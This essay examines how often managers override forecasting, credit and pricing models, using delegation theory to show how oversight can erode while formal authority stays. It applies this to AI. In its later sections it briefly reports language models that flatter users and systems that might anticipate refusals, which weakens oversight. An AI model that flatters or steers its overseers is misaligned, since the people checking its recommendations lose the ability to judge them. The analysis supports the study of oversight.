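# How Often Managers Override Analytic Models, and What It Predicts About Oversight of AI

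## Recommendations, approvals and overrides

Many organizations let a mathematical model propose a decision that a person can change. A supermarket chain's software proposes how many cartons of milk a store should order, and the store manager can order more. A bank's scoring formula rates an applicant too low for a loan, and a loan officer can lend anyway. The proposal, whether a forecast, a score, a price or an order, is a *recommendation*, and a human decision that departs from it is an *override*. Researchers in forecasting, retailing and banking have been counting overrides for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence on what people do when a model does the analysis and they make the final decision. The same question now applies to AI, because organizations that use AI systems for analysis usually keep a person in charge of the decision and rely on that person as a safeguard.

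### Analysts advise, executives decide

The arrangement goes back to operations research, the application of scientific method to running large organizations. The field began in Britain in the late 1930s, when Royal Air Force officers and civilian scientists worked out how to use the new radar to intercept enemy aircraft (Assad and Gass, 2011, *Profiles in Operations Research*). The US Navy set up its own group in 1942 under the physicist Philip Morse, who later turned the Navy work into a textbook with his colleague George Kimball. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), which first came out in classified form just after the war, used the wartime definition of the field: "a scientific method of providing executive departments with a quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations they control.

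The word "basis" there implies that the analyst supplies the numbers and somebody else decides. Morse and Kimball called it the "prerogative and responsibility of the executive officer" to add the remaining factors and reach the final decision. The Navy's Operations Research Group worked that way. According to its *ORG Summary Report 1 DEC 45* (1945), it mainly gave naval officers written documents that suggested an action or provided technical background so that the officer could decide.

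A committee of American scientists applied the same division of labor to business. Operations research "does not supplant executive judgment", they wrote in the National Research Council's *Operations Research* (1951), and responsibility for the decision stays with the administrator in any case. They expected the method to contribute little on questions of taste, ethics or the choice of key people. But they also expected analysis to solve some problems completely, and they saw freeing the executive's attention as a further benefit. So in those cases the executive would be responsible for a decision without contributing anything to it.

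In a 1941 note, reprinted in Story's *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy* (1968), the physicist Patrick Blackett gave two reasons for dividing the work between analysts and officers. War operations involved probability and the theory of errors, in which serving officers generally had no training. The best officers also held executive posts, so they had no time for detailed analysis. The officers who made the decisions were therefore the least able to redo the analysis behind them. This division was a sensible use of scarce talent, but it left open how an officer would know when the analysts were wrong.

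Captain W. D. Baker, who asked for the Navy group in March 1942, had faced this problem with British analyses. His anti-submarine unit relied on them and found them invaluable. But in a letter that the Operations Research Group preserved, he doubted that the Navy should accept British conclusions without a chance to evaluate the data through a similar process of its own. He proposed more analysts, five for statistics and five for analysis, and did not propose that commanders check the mathematics themselves.

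### What the systems produce

A demand forecasting system uses each product's past sales, often by warehouse or store, to produce an expected quantity for the coming weeks or months. One common method, exponential smoothing, moves the old forecast part of the way toward the latest sales figure. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, a forecast of 100 followed by sales of 150 gives a new forecast of 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110. The formula doesn't account for a promotion that starts on Monday or a large customer that is about to close, but a demand planner may know about both. Facts that the planner has and the model lacks are called *private information*, and they are the best reason to involve a person. The planner reviews the forecasts, changes some of them (forecasters call this an adjustment) and approves the numbers that purchasing and production will use, often after meeting with sales and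 finance staff.

A credit score compresses what a lender knows about an applicant into one number. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US bank supervisor's manual for its examiners, explains how modelers build one. They start from a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applications. They look for the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad and assign points to each answer, and an applicant's score is the total. The bank's management then chooses a cut-off, and the bank lends to applicants who score at or above it and declines those below. Some banks also define a band of scores in which a person reviews the application. Approving someone below the cut-off is a low-side override, and declining someone above it is a high-side override. Management signs off on the cut-off, which settles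 thousands of cases at once, but a loan officer may or may not sign off on each individual case.

Retailers use models to recommend stock orders and prices. The simplest stock system sets an order point for each item, which is the stock level at which it proposes an order. If a store sells 10 units a day, delivery takes 4 days and the retailer wants 15 units in reserve, the order point is 55. A pricing system estimates how strongly sales respond to price and proposes the most profitable price. For an item that costs $4, if each 1% rise in price cuts unit sales by about 3%, the best price is $6. A store manager or buyer typically approves the orders, and a category manager, who runs a group of related products, approves the prices. Approval becomes less thorough as the number of recommendations grows. Little (2004), in *Comments on “Models and Managers”*, quotes an email from Marshall Fisher,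 a fellow model builder who had worked on retail systems that set order points for millions of combinations of store and item, too many for anyone to read through.

### Three arrangements

What happens when a person does nothing is a better guide to how much control they have over these systems than their job title.

Sometimes a person makes the decision after receiving advice. For example, no order goes out if the naval officer ignores the memorandum, so the officer has to act to accept the advice as well as to reject it.

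In other systems, the model's output stands unless someone intervenes. For example, a planner may have until Friday evening to change a forecast before it goes to purchasing. Doing nothing counts as agreement, so the log entry is the same whether the planner checked every line and found nothing to change or was on holiday.

In the remaining arrangement, the person sees only exceptions. A rule picks out the unusual cases, such as loan applications inside the score band or orders above a certain size, and the rest go through without human review. The person has control over the unreviewed cases only to the extent that they helped write the rule.

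Organizations move between these arrangements, usually toward less human involvement. Fisher told Little that models end up either fully automated or in a *decision support system*, software that gives recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. Managers had been slow to use models, and Fisher found that those with final responsibility would not carry out recommendations they did not understand, so simple, transparent models did better in decision support. But after using such a model for a while, Fisher said, a user "may tire of the care and feeding" of the system and understand more precisely what he or she wants, at which point the organization can sometimes switch to automation.

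Fisher meant this as good news, and Little concluded that managers can come to trust even complex models once there is enough evidence that the models are valid. But Fisher's account mixes two different reasons for letting go, which look the same from the outside. A manager may have learned what the model can do and so have grounds for trusting it, or may be tired of looking after it and have no such grounds.

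### Adherence, ratification and selective override

*Adherence* is the share of recommendations that people leave unchanged, and the *override rate* is the share that they change. Both can be calculated from a system log. *Ratification* means approving a recommendation without an independent check that could have led to a different decision, which the log doesn't show. Suppose one planner telephones the main customers, makes a separate estimate and arrives at the model's figure, while another just clicks "approve". The log records adherence for both, but only the second planner ratified the recommendation. Both planners have formal authority, the recognized right to decide, but only the first exercises real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

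A *warranted override* is one that the information available at the time supported, even if it turns out badly. If a planner cuts a forecast because a customer has announced a closure, the override is warranted even if the customer later changes course. People show *selective override* across a set of decisions when they change wrong recommendations more often than right ones. A person who checks competently should produce this pattern, but it is much harder to measure than an override rate.

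### What the rate is a share of

The same behavior can produce very different override rates, depending on the denominator. If a bank receives 10,000 applications, 3,000 fall below the cut-off, and loan officers approve 150 of those 3,000 and change nothing else, the override rate is 1.5% of all applications, 5% of the applications that failed, or 2.1% of the loans approved. Any of these would be reasonable to publish. The gap is wider with exception handling. If a system generates 10,000 orders and shows a buyer 200, and the buyer changes 60, the buyer overrides 30% of the orders shown and 0.6% of all orders.

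Override rates leave out some model outputs because managers don't recognize them as model outputs. Little describes models built into the databases that market research firms sell to grocery manufacturers. These *embedded models* use supermarket scanner records to estimate how much a promotion lifted sales. Managers tend not to realize that a model is involved, and they call the estimates "data". Since managers who take an estimate for a fact don't see a recommendation to override, a company could report a healthy override rate on its visible recommendations while most of its reliance on models went unrecorded.

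Override rates can also be weighted by revenue. A planner who changes 50 forecasts out of 1,000 has a rate of 5% by count. If those 50 products bring in 40% of revenue, the rate by revenue is 40%, but if they are slow-moving spare parts, it may be well under 1%. Neither rate reflects the size of the change, so moving a forecast from 100 to 101 and moving it from 100 to 200 both count as one override. From here on, override rates are by count unless another weighting is stated.

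### Two firms with the same rate

Suppose the denominator and the weighting are settled. Two firms each receive 1,000 recommendations of equal value, 50 of them wrong, and each firm overrides 50 recommendations. Assume for simplicity that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and overriding a right one introduces an error.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations changed | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
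| Right recommendations changed | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 94 |

Both firms report a 5% override rate, but only A's checking is useful. A's staff catch 80% of the errors and override about 1% of the sound recommendations. B's staff catch 6% of the errors and override 5% of the sound recommendations. They may be working very hard, but their 50 overrides caught three errors, and 50 chosen at random would be expected to catch two or three. If B had accepted every recommendation, it would have finished with 50 wrong decisions instead of 94.

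A little algebra shows why the rate cannot separate the two. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that people change, and *f* the share of right ones that they change. The override rate is then

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f.

Checking is selective when *h* is larger than *f*. Even a company that knows both *r* and *e* can't calculate *h* and *f*, because it has one equation and two unknowns. A low *r* could mean that the model is rarely wrong and people catch most of its errors, or that the model is often wrong and nobody is checking.

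Once the error rate is known, the override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors people caught. They cannot have changed more wrong recommendations than they changed in total, so *h* can be at most *r*/*e*. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and staff override 1%, they caught at most a fifth of the errors. A very low override rate is therefore evidence of weak checking only when the error rate is known to be substantial.

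The value of *e* is often hard to obtain. A forecaster eventually sees the sales figures, but a lender never finds out whether a declined applicant would have repaid. According to the FDIC manual, modelers therefore have to make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed. A bank can track the results of its low-side overrides, where it made the loan, but it mostly has to guess about its high-side overrides, where it declined the applicant.

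A low override rate can reflect either justified trust or lost control. One claim about AI is that people could gradually lose control while formally keeping the right to decide. Override rates would fall in that case, but they would also fall if attentive people were using a steadily improving model. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the log: how often the recommendations were wrong, whether people overrode the wrong ones, and whether they change more recommendations when the model gets worse. The last is especially useful because someone can test it deliberately, by inserting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many people correct.

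## Why a manager with the final say may approve without checking

A manager who can overrule every recommendation may still have good reason to stop checking most of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why this happens with human subordinates. They modeled a superior who can reverse anything a subordinate proposes and asked how much effort the superior would put into gathering information before deciding. Their examples included a chief executive and a division manager, and a thesis adviser and a student. Much of their reasoning also applies to a planner using a forecasting system, though some of it doesn't.

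### The manager's choice

A *principal* (the superior) and an *agent* (the subordinate) must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. At least one project would do serious harm, so neither party picks blindly. Doing nothing yields zero. The principal's favorite project is worth B to the principal. The agent may prefer a different project because it brings perks or a better career, and on average the agent's favorite is worth αB to the principal. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures *congruence*, or how closely their aims agree.

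The agent investigates and, with probability e, learns what all the projects are worth. (This e is not the error rate from the earlier algebra.) An agent who learns nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. The principal also investigates and, with probability E, learns the same facts. The time and effort this takes, g(E), rises more and more steeply as E increases.

With probability E, then, the principal is informed and picks the best project whatever the agent proposed, which contributes EB. With probability 1 − E the principal knows nothing. If the agent is informed, the principal approves the agent's proposal, which is worth αB on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is

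EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The middle term covers cases where an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal. The agent has real authority in those cases, although the principal keeps formal authority. Approving is also the principal's best choice, because refusing yields zero and any other project could be the harmful one.

To find the best E, suppose the principal checks slightly more. Each extra unit of E brings in B, but it also displaces eαB that the principal would have received anyway by approving the agent's proposal. The net gain is B(1 − αe) per unit. More checking pays until that gain equals the cost of the last bit of effort, g′(E):

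B(1 − αe) = g′(E).

Since g′ rises with E, anything that shrinks the left side also shrinks E. The principal therefore checks less when the agent is better informed or when their aims are closer, and checks more when the stakes are higher. The principal leaves many proposals unexamined even while knowing e and α exactly, and neither laziness nor misplaced trust plays a part in this.

The agent makes a similar calculation, gathering information until its marginal cost equals (1 − E)b, where b is the agent's private benefit from getting his or her preferred project. The agent therefore works harder when the principal interferes less.

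### A better agent and a later surprise

Software doesn't choose how hard to work, so we can treat e as given. Let B = 1, α = 0.8 and g(E) = 0.625E². This cost function is simpler than Aghion and Tirole's, whose marginal cost becomes infinite as E approaches certainty. Then g′(E) = 1.25E, and the condition gives E = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8e).

The table compares an agent who is informed half the time with one who is informed 95% of the time. In the last column, α drops to 0.5, but the principal doesn't know this and checks as much as before. The override rates rely on an additional assumption, a special case in Aghion and Tirole, that only two projects are worth considering and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. An informed principal who disagrees with a proposal then overrides it, so the probability of an override is E(1 − α).

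| | e = 0.5, α = 0.8 | e = 0.95, α = 0.8 | e = 0.95, α falls to 0.5 unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal is informed (E) | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Decisions the agent controls, (1 − E)e | 26% | 77% | 77% |
| Override rate | 9.6% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

From the first column to the second, the principal loses control of about half of all decisions but is much better off, with a payoff of 0.78. Anyone who objects to the loss of control has to explain what is wrong with that payoff.

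The last column shows that the principal loses 0.23 when α falls, which is the size of the fall (0.3) times the share of decisions that the agent controls (77%). With the less informed agent, the principal would have lost only 0.08 from the same fall. A better-informed agent therefore exposes the principal to a larger loss if the agent's aims change.

A principal who noticed that α had fallen to 0.5 would raise E to 0.42, but this would improve the payoff by only about 0.03. Most of the damage comes from having worse proposals, and a proposal worth half as much as the best one is still better than doing nothing. Noticing matters much more if the proposals become harmful. If α is −1, which is outside the range Aghion and Tirole allow in their main model, a principal who doesn't notice ends up with a payoff of −0.60, while one who does notice rejects every unchecked proposal, raises E to 0.8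 and gets 0.40. In this model, then, losing control without noticing is dangerous mainly when unchecked recommendations can be worse than no action.

A fall in α is easier to notice when there are many decisions. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the principal in the last two columns is informed about 192 of them, and disagreements among those would rise from about 38 to about 96, which is hard to miss. Out of 20 recommendations, the principal is informed about roughly four of them, and disagreements would rise from roughly one to roughly two. An unnoticed fall is therefore more plausible for rare, large decisions than for weekly store orders. A single measurement of the override rate wouldn't reveal the fall in either case, since the rate is 9.6% in both the first column and the last.

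### Overload, urgency and effort

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. Overload is the most obvious. If one principal supervises m agents and the cost depends on total effort, the example's quadratic cost function divides E, the principal's chance of being informed about each proposal, by m. With ten half-informed agents, that chance falls from 48% to 4.8%. Company records can show how much workload matters in practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same problem for AI, calling it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

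Urgency can lead a principal to approve without checking because delay loses earnings. Suppose the principal can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and the product earns nothing until the principal approves it. Waiting a day gives up a day's earnings from the agent's version, worth α, for a chance h of discovering the better version, which would earn an extra 1 − α on each of the T days left. Ignoring interest, the principal should approve at once if hT is below α/(1 − α). With α = 0.8, that threshold is 4. If a product will sell for fewer than 40 days, a manager with a 10% chance per day of finding the better version should therefore approve it without checking.

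The other conditions on the list also make a superior less likely to intervene. When several owners share the returns, each has less reason to check and may rely on the others. Good performance measures let a superior pay a subordinate for results, and a well-paid subordinate needs less watching. A superior may also choose not to intervene in minor matters, to build a reputation for not interfering. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the superior knows of a better option and still lets the subordinate's choice stand.

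A manager may even accept advice that is worse than his or her own judgment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who gains γ for a correct decision, loses β for a wrong one and pays an effort cost λ to work out the answer alone. That person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P(AI correct) ≥ P(person correct) − λ/(γ + β).

If a right decision earns 60, a wrong one loses 40, and the effort of deciding independently counts as a loss of 5, someone who would be right 90% of the time on their own should accept advice that is right only 86% of the time. The organization might prefer the extra four points of accuracy, but the person deciding has to do the work. Higher stakes narrow the gap between that person's own accuracy and the lowest accuracy they should accept from advice. The gap closes entirely only if independent work takes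 no effort or the employer pays extra for it.

People may keep control more often than these formulas predict. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory delegation game in which participants often kept authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those in control put in too much effort, and many subordinates put in too little. Managers may well check more than the theory implies, although someone approving the five-hundredth forecast of the week is probably less drawn to control.

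### How often a careful manager would override

Override rates also fall when there is less to correct. Suppose a manager makes an independent estimate for every product, however good the forecasting model is. The model's forecast M equals true demand plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s_M. The manager's estimate H equals true demand plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s_H. With no other information, the best combined estimate is

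C = M + w(H − M), where w = s_M² / (s_M² + s_H²).

The weight w on the manager's view shrinks as the model improves. Assume that changing a forecast is worth the trouble only if C differs from M by more than 5 units. The disagreement H − M has variance s_M² + s_H², so the gap between C and M has standard deviation

s = s_M² / √(s_M² + s_H²).

The warranted override rate is the chance that a normal variable with this spread lands more than 5 units from zero, or 2 × [1 − Φ(5/s)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

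If both errors have a standard deviation of 10, w is 0.5, s is 7.1 and the warranted rate is 48%. If the model's error then halves to 5 while the manager's stays at 10, w drops to 0.2, s to 2.2 and the warranted rate to about 2.5%. The manager used to act on any disagreement of more than 10 units and now needs one of more than 25. A company that watched its override rate fall from 48% to 2.5% might conclude that its planners had stopped trying, even though they were working as hard and as well as before.

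A manager's work adds less when the model is more accurate. If the manager and the model each have an error of 10, combining their estimates reduces the error to 7.1. If the model's error is 5 and the manager's is still 10, combining them only reduces the error from 5 to 4.5. At some point the manager will ask whether that half unit is worth the hours, which is again the principal's problem of how much to check.

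The 2.5% depends heavily on the assumptions. If the manager and the model rely on the same sales history, their errors will be correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the manager's estimate adds nothing once the model's error is down to 5, and the warranted rate is zero. Private information raises the rate. If the manager has decisive news, such as a large customer's closure, on 3% of products, the warranted rate can't fall below about 3%, however accurate the model is in ordinary weeks.

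The test with planted errors would still work here. A careful manager who now overrides only 2.5% of ordinary forecasts would change a forecast that is 50 units too high about 99% of the time. The principal in the table who is informed 19% of the time would catch about 19% of such errors.

### When a decision hides the evidence

Both calculations assume that the manager knows how good the model is. A forecaster can eventually learn this from sales figures, though they understate demand if the product ran out. For other decisions, as with declined loan applicants, the choice determines whether any evidence appears. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient needed one, but may not find out after sending the patient home instead.

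De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyzed what a person can learn under these conditions. In their model, a decision-maker and a machine both assess a long series of cases. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and updates a belief about this from results that come in only when the decision-maker acts.

A doctor who trusts a machine and does a biopsy only when it flags a patient sees its hits and false alarms, but never its misses or correct all-clears. Suppose the better type of machine flags 90% of patients who need a biopsy and 10% of those who don't, while the worse type flags 80% and 20%. Each hit then raises the odds that the machine is the better type by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each false alarm halves those odds, so it cancels about six hits. If only one patient in ten needs a biopsy, even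 the better machine produces as many false alarms as hits, and the doctor comes to trust it less.

Eventually the doctor goes back to relying on personal judgment and does biopsies on some patients the machine had cleared. Many of these biopsies turn out to be unnecessary, so the doctor's trust in the machine recovers. The doctor defers to it again, and false alarms accumulate again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the machine is better than the doctor but action is seldom warranted, the doctor's trust in the machine rises and falls forever. With the error rates above, "seldom" means that at most 40% of patients need a biopsy.

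When action is often warranted, the danger is instead trusting a worse machine too much, because it produces many visible hits while its misses stay hidden. If more than 60% of patients in the example need a biopsy, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one. The doctor could also settle on the correct belief, and the outcome depends partly on luck in the early cases.

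These results depend on what *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls verification bias, in which the person learns only from cases where he or she acted. A hospital could avoid this bias by following up a random sample of the patients it sent home, and a lender could do so by approving a few applicants below its cut-off to see how they repaid.

The setting itself can keep a person from finding out that a machine is better, as ESMT Berlin (2023) pointed out in announcing the research. A high override rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that managers dislike algorithms, though people often explain persistent overriding of a good model that way. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a decision-maker who can try a risky option or avoid it, and proves that someone who stops trying an option that rarely goes wrong will overestimate how often it does. Similarly, a manager who dropped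 a model after a few early failures could stay too pessimistic about it permanently.

### Software in the role of the agent

Aghion and Tirole's agent has personal interests, such as promotion or an easier job, which a forecasting model lacks. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, conclude that the formal vocabulary of delegation transfers well to AI agents, but the assumption of self-interest does not. They replace it with misalignment and drift, meaning that a system may have picked up dispositions that diverge from what its principal asked for. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) traces the divergence to biased training data, specification errors and poorly defined objectives, and describes it as "technically induced rather than motivational".

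Why a recommendation falls short hardly matters for the principal's half of the model. The checking condition contains α, and a recommendation can be worth 80% of the best one whether the shortfall comes from ambition or bad data.

The part of Aghion and Tirole's theory about the agent applies less well to software. Human subordinates show more initiative when the boss monitors them less, and Aghion and Tirole use this to argue that the best organizations always run with somewhat overloaded bosses. A company that overloads the people who review conventional software's output saves their time but gets no extra initiative from the software. Pay won't align the software with the company's interests either. To realign an AI agent's incentives, principals must understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based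 agentic systems* (2025).

A typical forecasting system also differs from Aghion and Tirole's agent, who admits to being uninformed, because it gives a number for every product, including those it has almost no data on. A lack of data therefore leads to bad recommendations, which lower α, rather than missing ones, which would lower e. The manager usually sees the recommendation before deciding whether to check it, and in that version of the model e drops out of the condition, leaving B(1 − α) = g′(E). So for most software the amount of checking depends on α alone, and α reflects both the quality of the data and the fit of the objective.

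In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) instead make the agent a human employee, while an AI investigates for the employer without effort. As the AI improves, the employee has less reason to investigate and may "fall asleep at the wheel". An employee who keeps the final say still investigates less, but the drop is smaller. With their quadratic cost function, both congruence parameters at 0.8 and all other values at 1, an employee without an AI always becomes informed, and the employer earns 0.80. With an AI that finds the right answer half the time, the employee's chance of being informed falls to 60% with the final say and 50% without it, and the employer earns 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. The employer would do better with no AI or a nearly perfect one. Controlled experiments have since measured how much less effort people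 make when advice improves.

Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, studied decision-makers with limited attention and found that a highly accurate machine can lead a person to think harder when that person is most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, trace Aghion and Tirole's result on initiative to the assumption that the principal's and agent's efforts substitute for each other. If the agent finds ideas and the principal tests them, their efforts can complement each other, and a principal who checks more can motivate the agent. An AI that generates options for a manager to test looks more like this second arrangement than one that issues finished forecasts does.

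### Knowing α

The largest gap is that Aghion and Tirole take α as given and known, though they note that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training or rules. A manager can at least learn a human subordinate's α over years of working together. Experience with software gives less assurance, because its α can fall when the market changes but the model does not, or when the supplier changes the model.

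Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examined the second possibility. A firm that buys a language model for decision support also takes on priorities that the vendor trained into it and doesn't disclose. Park gave several models business dilemmas, such as whether to halt a food production line when contamination was legal but rising, and then added pressure from shareholders, rivals or a looming bankruptcy. A GPT model switched its majority recommendation in 15 of 60 cases and a Claude model in 1 of 60. The owner may want a model to stick to the cautious answer, so this rigidity doesn't show that α is low. Park's more telling comparison was of one Llama model before and after its vendor's final training. Asked to rank the groups affected by a decision, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time before that training and 28% after it, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. These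 were small models, now more than a year old, but vendors can reorder the priorities of a model of any ability with the same training step, without telling its users, so a manager who carefully learned α for last year's model may be applying it to one with different priorities.

Managers may also misjudge α because the system is agreeable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research finding that language models validate their users more often than human judges do, and that people prefer and trust the more flattering models. The checking condition depends on the manager's estimate of α, so flattery lowers checking even when the recommendations are no better. Flattery also makes override counts harder to interpret. Aghion and Tirole warned that counting how often bosses overrule subordinates misses the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal.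 A system trained on user approval might learn to anticipate refusals in this way, which a traditional forecasting formula doesn't do.

The cost of checking can also change, and it probably rises when people stop practicing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of verification determines whether people stay actively engaged when an organization deploys AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* adds that it is harder for an agency to take back a delegated decision once it has replaced its experts. The worked example assumed that the principal could resume checking at the original cost. If years of approving without checking have doubled the cost of an investigation, a principal who discovers that α has fallen to 0.5 would choose an E of 0.21 instead of 0.42.

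## What managers and analysts have said about using models

For the first decades of business computing, the people involved complained that managers ignored the models, whereas theory predicts that managers will approve many good recommendations without checking them. By 2004 one of the best-known critics thought more managers than ever were using models, many without realizing it. The evidence for the early complaint and for the critic's later view is mostly testimony, and more of it comes from analysts than from managers.

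### Who would make the decisions

In a 1958 article, the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would change who held control inside companies. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, list them among the writers who expected control to become more centralized. Later writers also credit them with predicting fewer layers of middle managers.

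Leavitt made a similar argument in a talk, *The Manager Of Tomorrow* (Leavitt, 1963). He said that earlier technology had changed products or the work of hourly employees, and top managers could adopt it without changing how they managed. A computer, however, could help with the decisions themselves, from inventory to promotions. He expected companies to make fewer scattered decisions and more big ones as information was collected in central places. He also thought that once the tools existed to solve a problem systematically, nobody would have a reasonable excuse for solving it by intuition. Faster results would also expose mistakes that slow feedback had hidden, especially in marketing and advertising.

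If Leavitt was right, managers had a reason besides accuracy to follow a model. A manager who overrides the model and is wrong probably has more to explain than one who follows it and is wrong.

The evidence never settled whether information technology would reduce the number of middle managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites an estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of American middle management jobs, or about two million. But *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) cites earlier research in which the technology increased middle management, and describes thirty years of inconsistent findings. Headcounts are also a poor measure of managers' control, since a company can keep all its middle managers and have them approve whatever a system proposes.

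### What managers and researchers should know about each other

Analysts soon had a more immediate worry, which was what researchers and managers should each do so that managers would use research results. They called this the problem of implementation. Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and The Manager*, sorted the profession's opinions into four positions, which Vollmer (1965) describes clearly in *Commentary*.

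| Position | What researchers should do | What managers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Design a workable solution | Accept or reject it as they see fit |
| Communication | Make their work understandable | Understand what researchers do and why |
| Persuasion | Learn enough about managers to overcome their resistance | Accept the recommendation |
| Mutual understanding | Understand managers' problems and outlook | Understand researchers' problems and outlook |

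Churchman and Schainblatt argued for mutual understanding between managers and analysts. They found separate functions, communication and persuasion inadequate. Separate functions is close to the wartime division of labor. Persuasion carries the greatest risk that managers will approve a model without scrutiny, because a persuasive analyst will win approval whether or not the manager could have spotted an error. Vollmer warned that such analysts could damage a company by selling it solutions to problems the analysts had not understood.

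Stafford Beer, a British management scientist who also replied to the article, doubted that analysts merely advised. Beer (1965), in *Commentary*, imagined an analyst who tells a manager that course A offers a 75% chance of a $1 million profit and course B a 90% chance of bankruptcy, then adds that the decision is the manager's, although the manager has nothing left to decide. Beer wrote that researchers often make decisions, while denying it, through how they model a situation and select the evidence. Beer also thought that a manager who accepts a proposal is mainly accepting the person who made it.

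This is an early description of formal authority without real authority, and Beer himself sold such analyses. He did not conclude that managers should defer to them. When a manager was sure he was right, Beer took "a very long look" before contradicting him. Beer saw trouble mainly when managers had no idea what to do and pretended they did.

Bennis (1965), in *Commentary*, questioned whether researchers and managers needed to understand each other. Bennis had seen them collaborate well without mutual understanding and thought that trust and honest communication could be enough, especially on problems that didn't involve human values. That may be enough for managers to use the results, but it gives less assurance that they can check them, because a manager who trusts an analyst but doesn't understand the analysis can catch only the errors that show up in the answer.

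A 1974 survey that reused the article's title, *The Researcher and the Manager*, found that researchers and managers both rejected keeping their functions separate and favored mutual understanding, though neither group thought any single position sufficient. These were opinions about how people should work together. It is easy to agree that mutual understanding is desirable, and the answers don't show how many managers could have followed the mathematics.

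### Little's complaint

The MIT professor John Little spent the 1960s building marketing models with managers at several large companies. *Models and Managers* (Little, 1970) opens with the complaint that managers "practically never use" management science models. Little later called it a protest paper. Management science had become more mathematical, and a shrinking share of its journal articles reported work that anyone had put into practice.

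Little gave four reasons why managers left models alone:

- Good models were hard to find, and many omitted the variables that managers controlled.
- Good estimates of the numbers inside the models were even harder to find.
- Managers didn't understand the models, so they fell back on very simple mental ones, often considering one variable at a time.
- Most models were incomplete on critical issues, often because builders left out whatever they couldn't measure credibly.

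Only the third reason is about the manager's understanding. The others are faults in the models or their data, and a manager who ignored a sales model that left out advertising may have been right. Managers who rarely use a model, like those who often override one, can therefore be responding sensibly to bad recommendations.

Little's remedy was a kind of model he called a decision calculus, which had to meet six requirements. It should be simple, meaning easy to understand, and robust, meaning that it's hard to get absurd answers from it. It should be adaptive, so that users can adjust it as new information arrives, and as complete as possible, even if somebody has to estimate an important effect by judgment. It should also be easy to communicate with, so that a manager can quickly change the inputs and understand the outputs, and easy to control, by which Little meant that the user knows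 what inputs would produce a desired output.

When a model is easy to control, counting overrides can miss managers' interventions. For the earlier $4 item, a pricing system recommends $6 because each 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 3%. A manager who would rather charge $5 can override the price. But if the system accepts judgmental inputs, the manager can instead enter 5% for the sales response, and the system will recommend $5. When the manager approves that recommendation, the log records full adherence, even though the manager decided the price.

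The evidence was mixed on whether judgmental inputs led to better decisions. Little lists two field experiments, published in 1965 and 1977, and a 1980 laboratory study in which people made better decisions when they used a model containing judgmental estimates. In two other sets of laboratory experiments, published in 1981, people who used a model based on their own judgments made worse decisions on average.

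### How rare was use?

Other observers agreed with Little that managers rarely used models. Keen's *A Clinical Approach to the Implementation of OR/MS/MIS Projects* (1975) collected several of their findings. Churchman looked through six years of a British operations research journal and found almost no sign that anyone had used the models in it. Of 150 articles that the applications series of *Management Science* published between January 1971 and June 1973, only 3% represented implementation. A survey of transportation planning models found that the people who commissioned them seldom used even the ones that worked.

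*A Survey of Management Science Implementation Problems* (1979) repeats an estimate that companies fully implemented only about 40% of management science projects. The article treats this as a poor record, but 40% is far from "practically never". The two claims most likely differ because they count different things. "Practically never" refers to methods in journals, which were mainly new, while the 40% refers to projects, which may have included many routine applications.

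Journals were also a poor guide to how often models were used. Little later called published papers the tip of the iceberg, because only the first study of a new idea went to a journal, while some models were then applied hundreds or even thousands of times. Beer doubted that even 5% of Britain's civilian work had appeared in print, because managers disliked seeing their inadequacies published. The complaint of the 1970s is therefore good evidence that academics were writing models nobody used, but weaker evidence that managers were working without models.

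### Grayson and Ackoff

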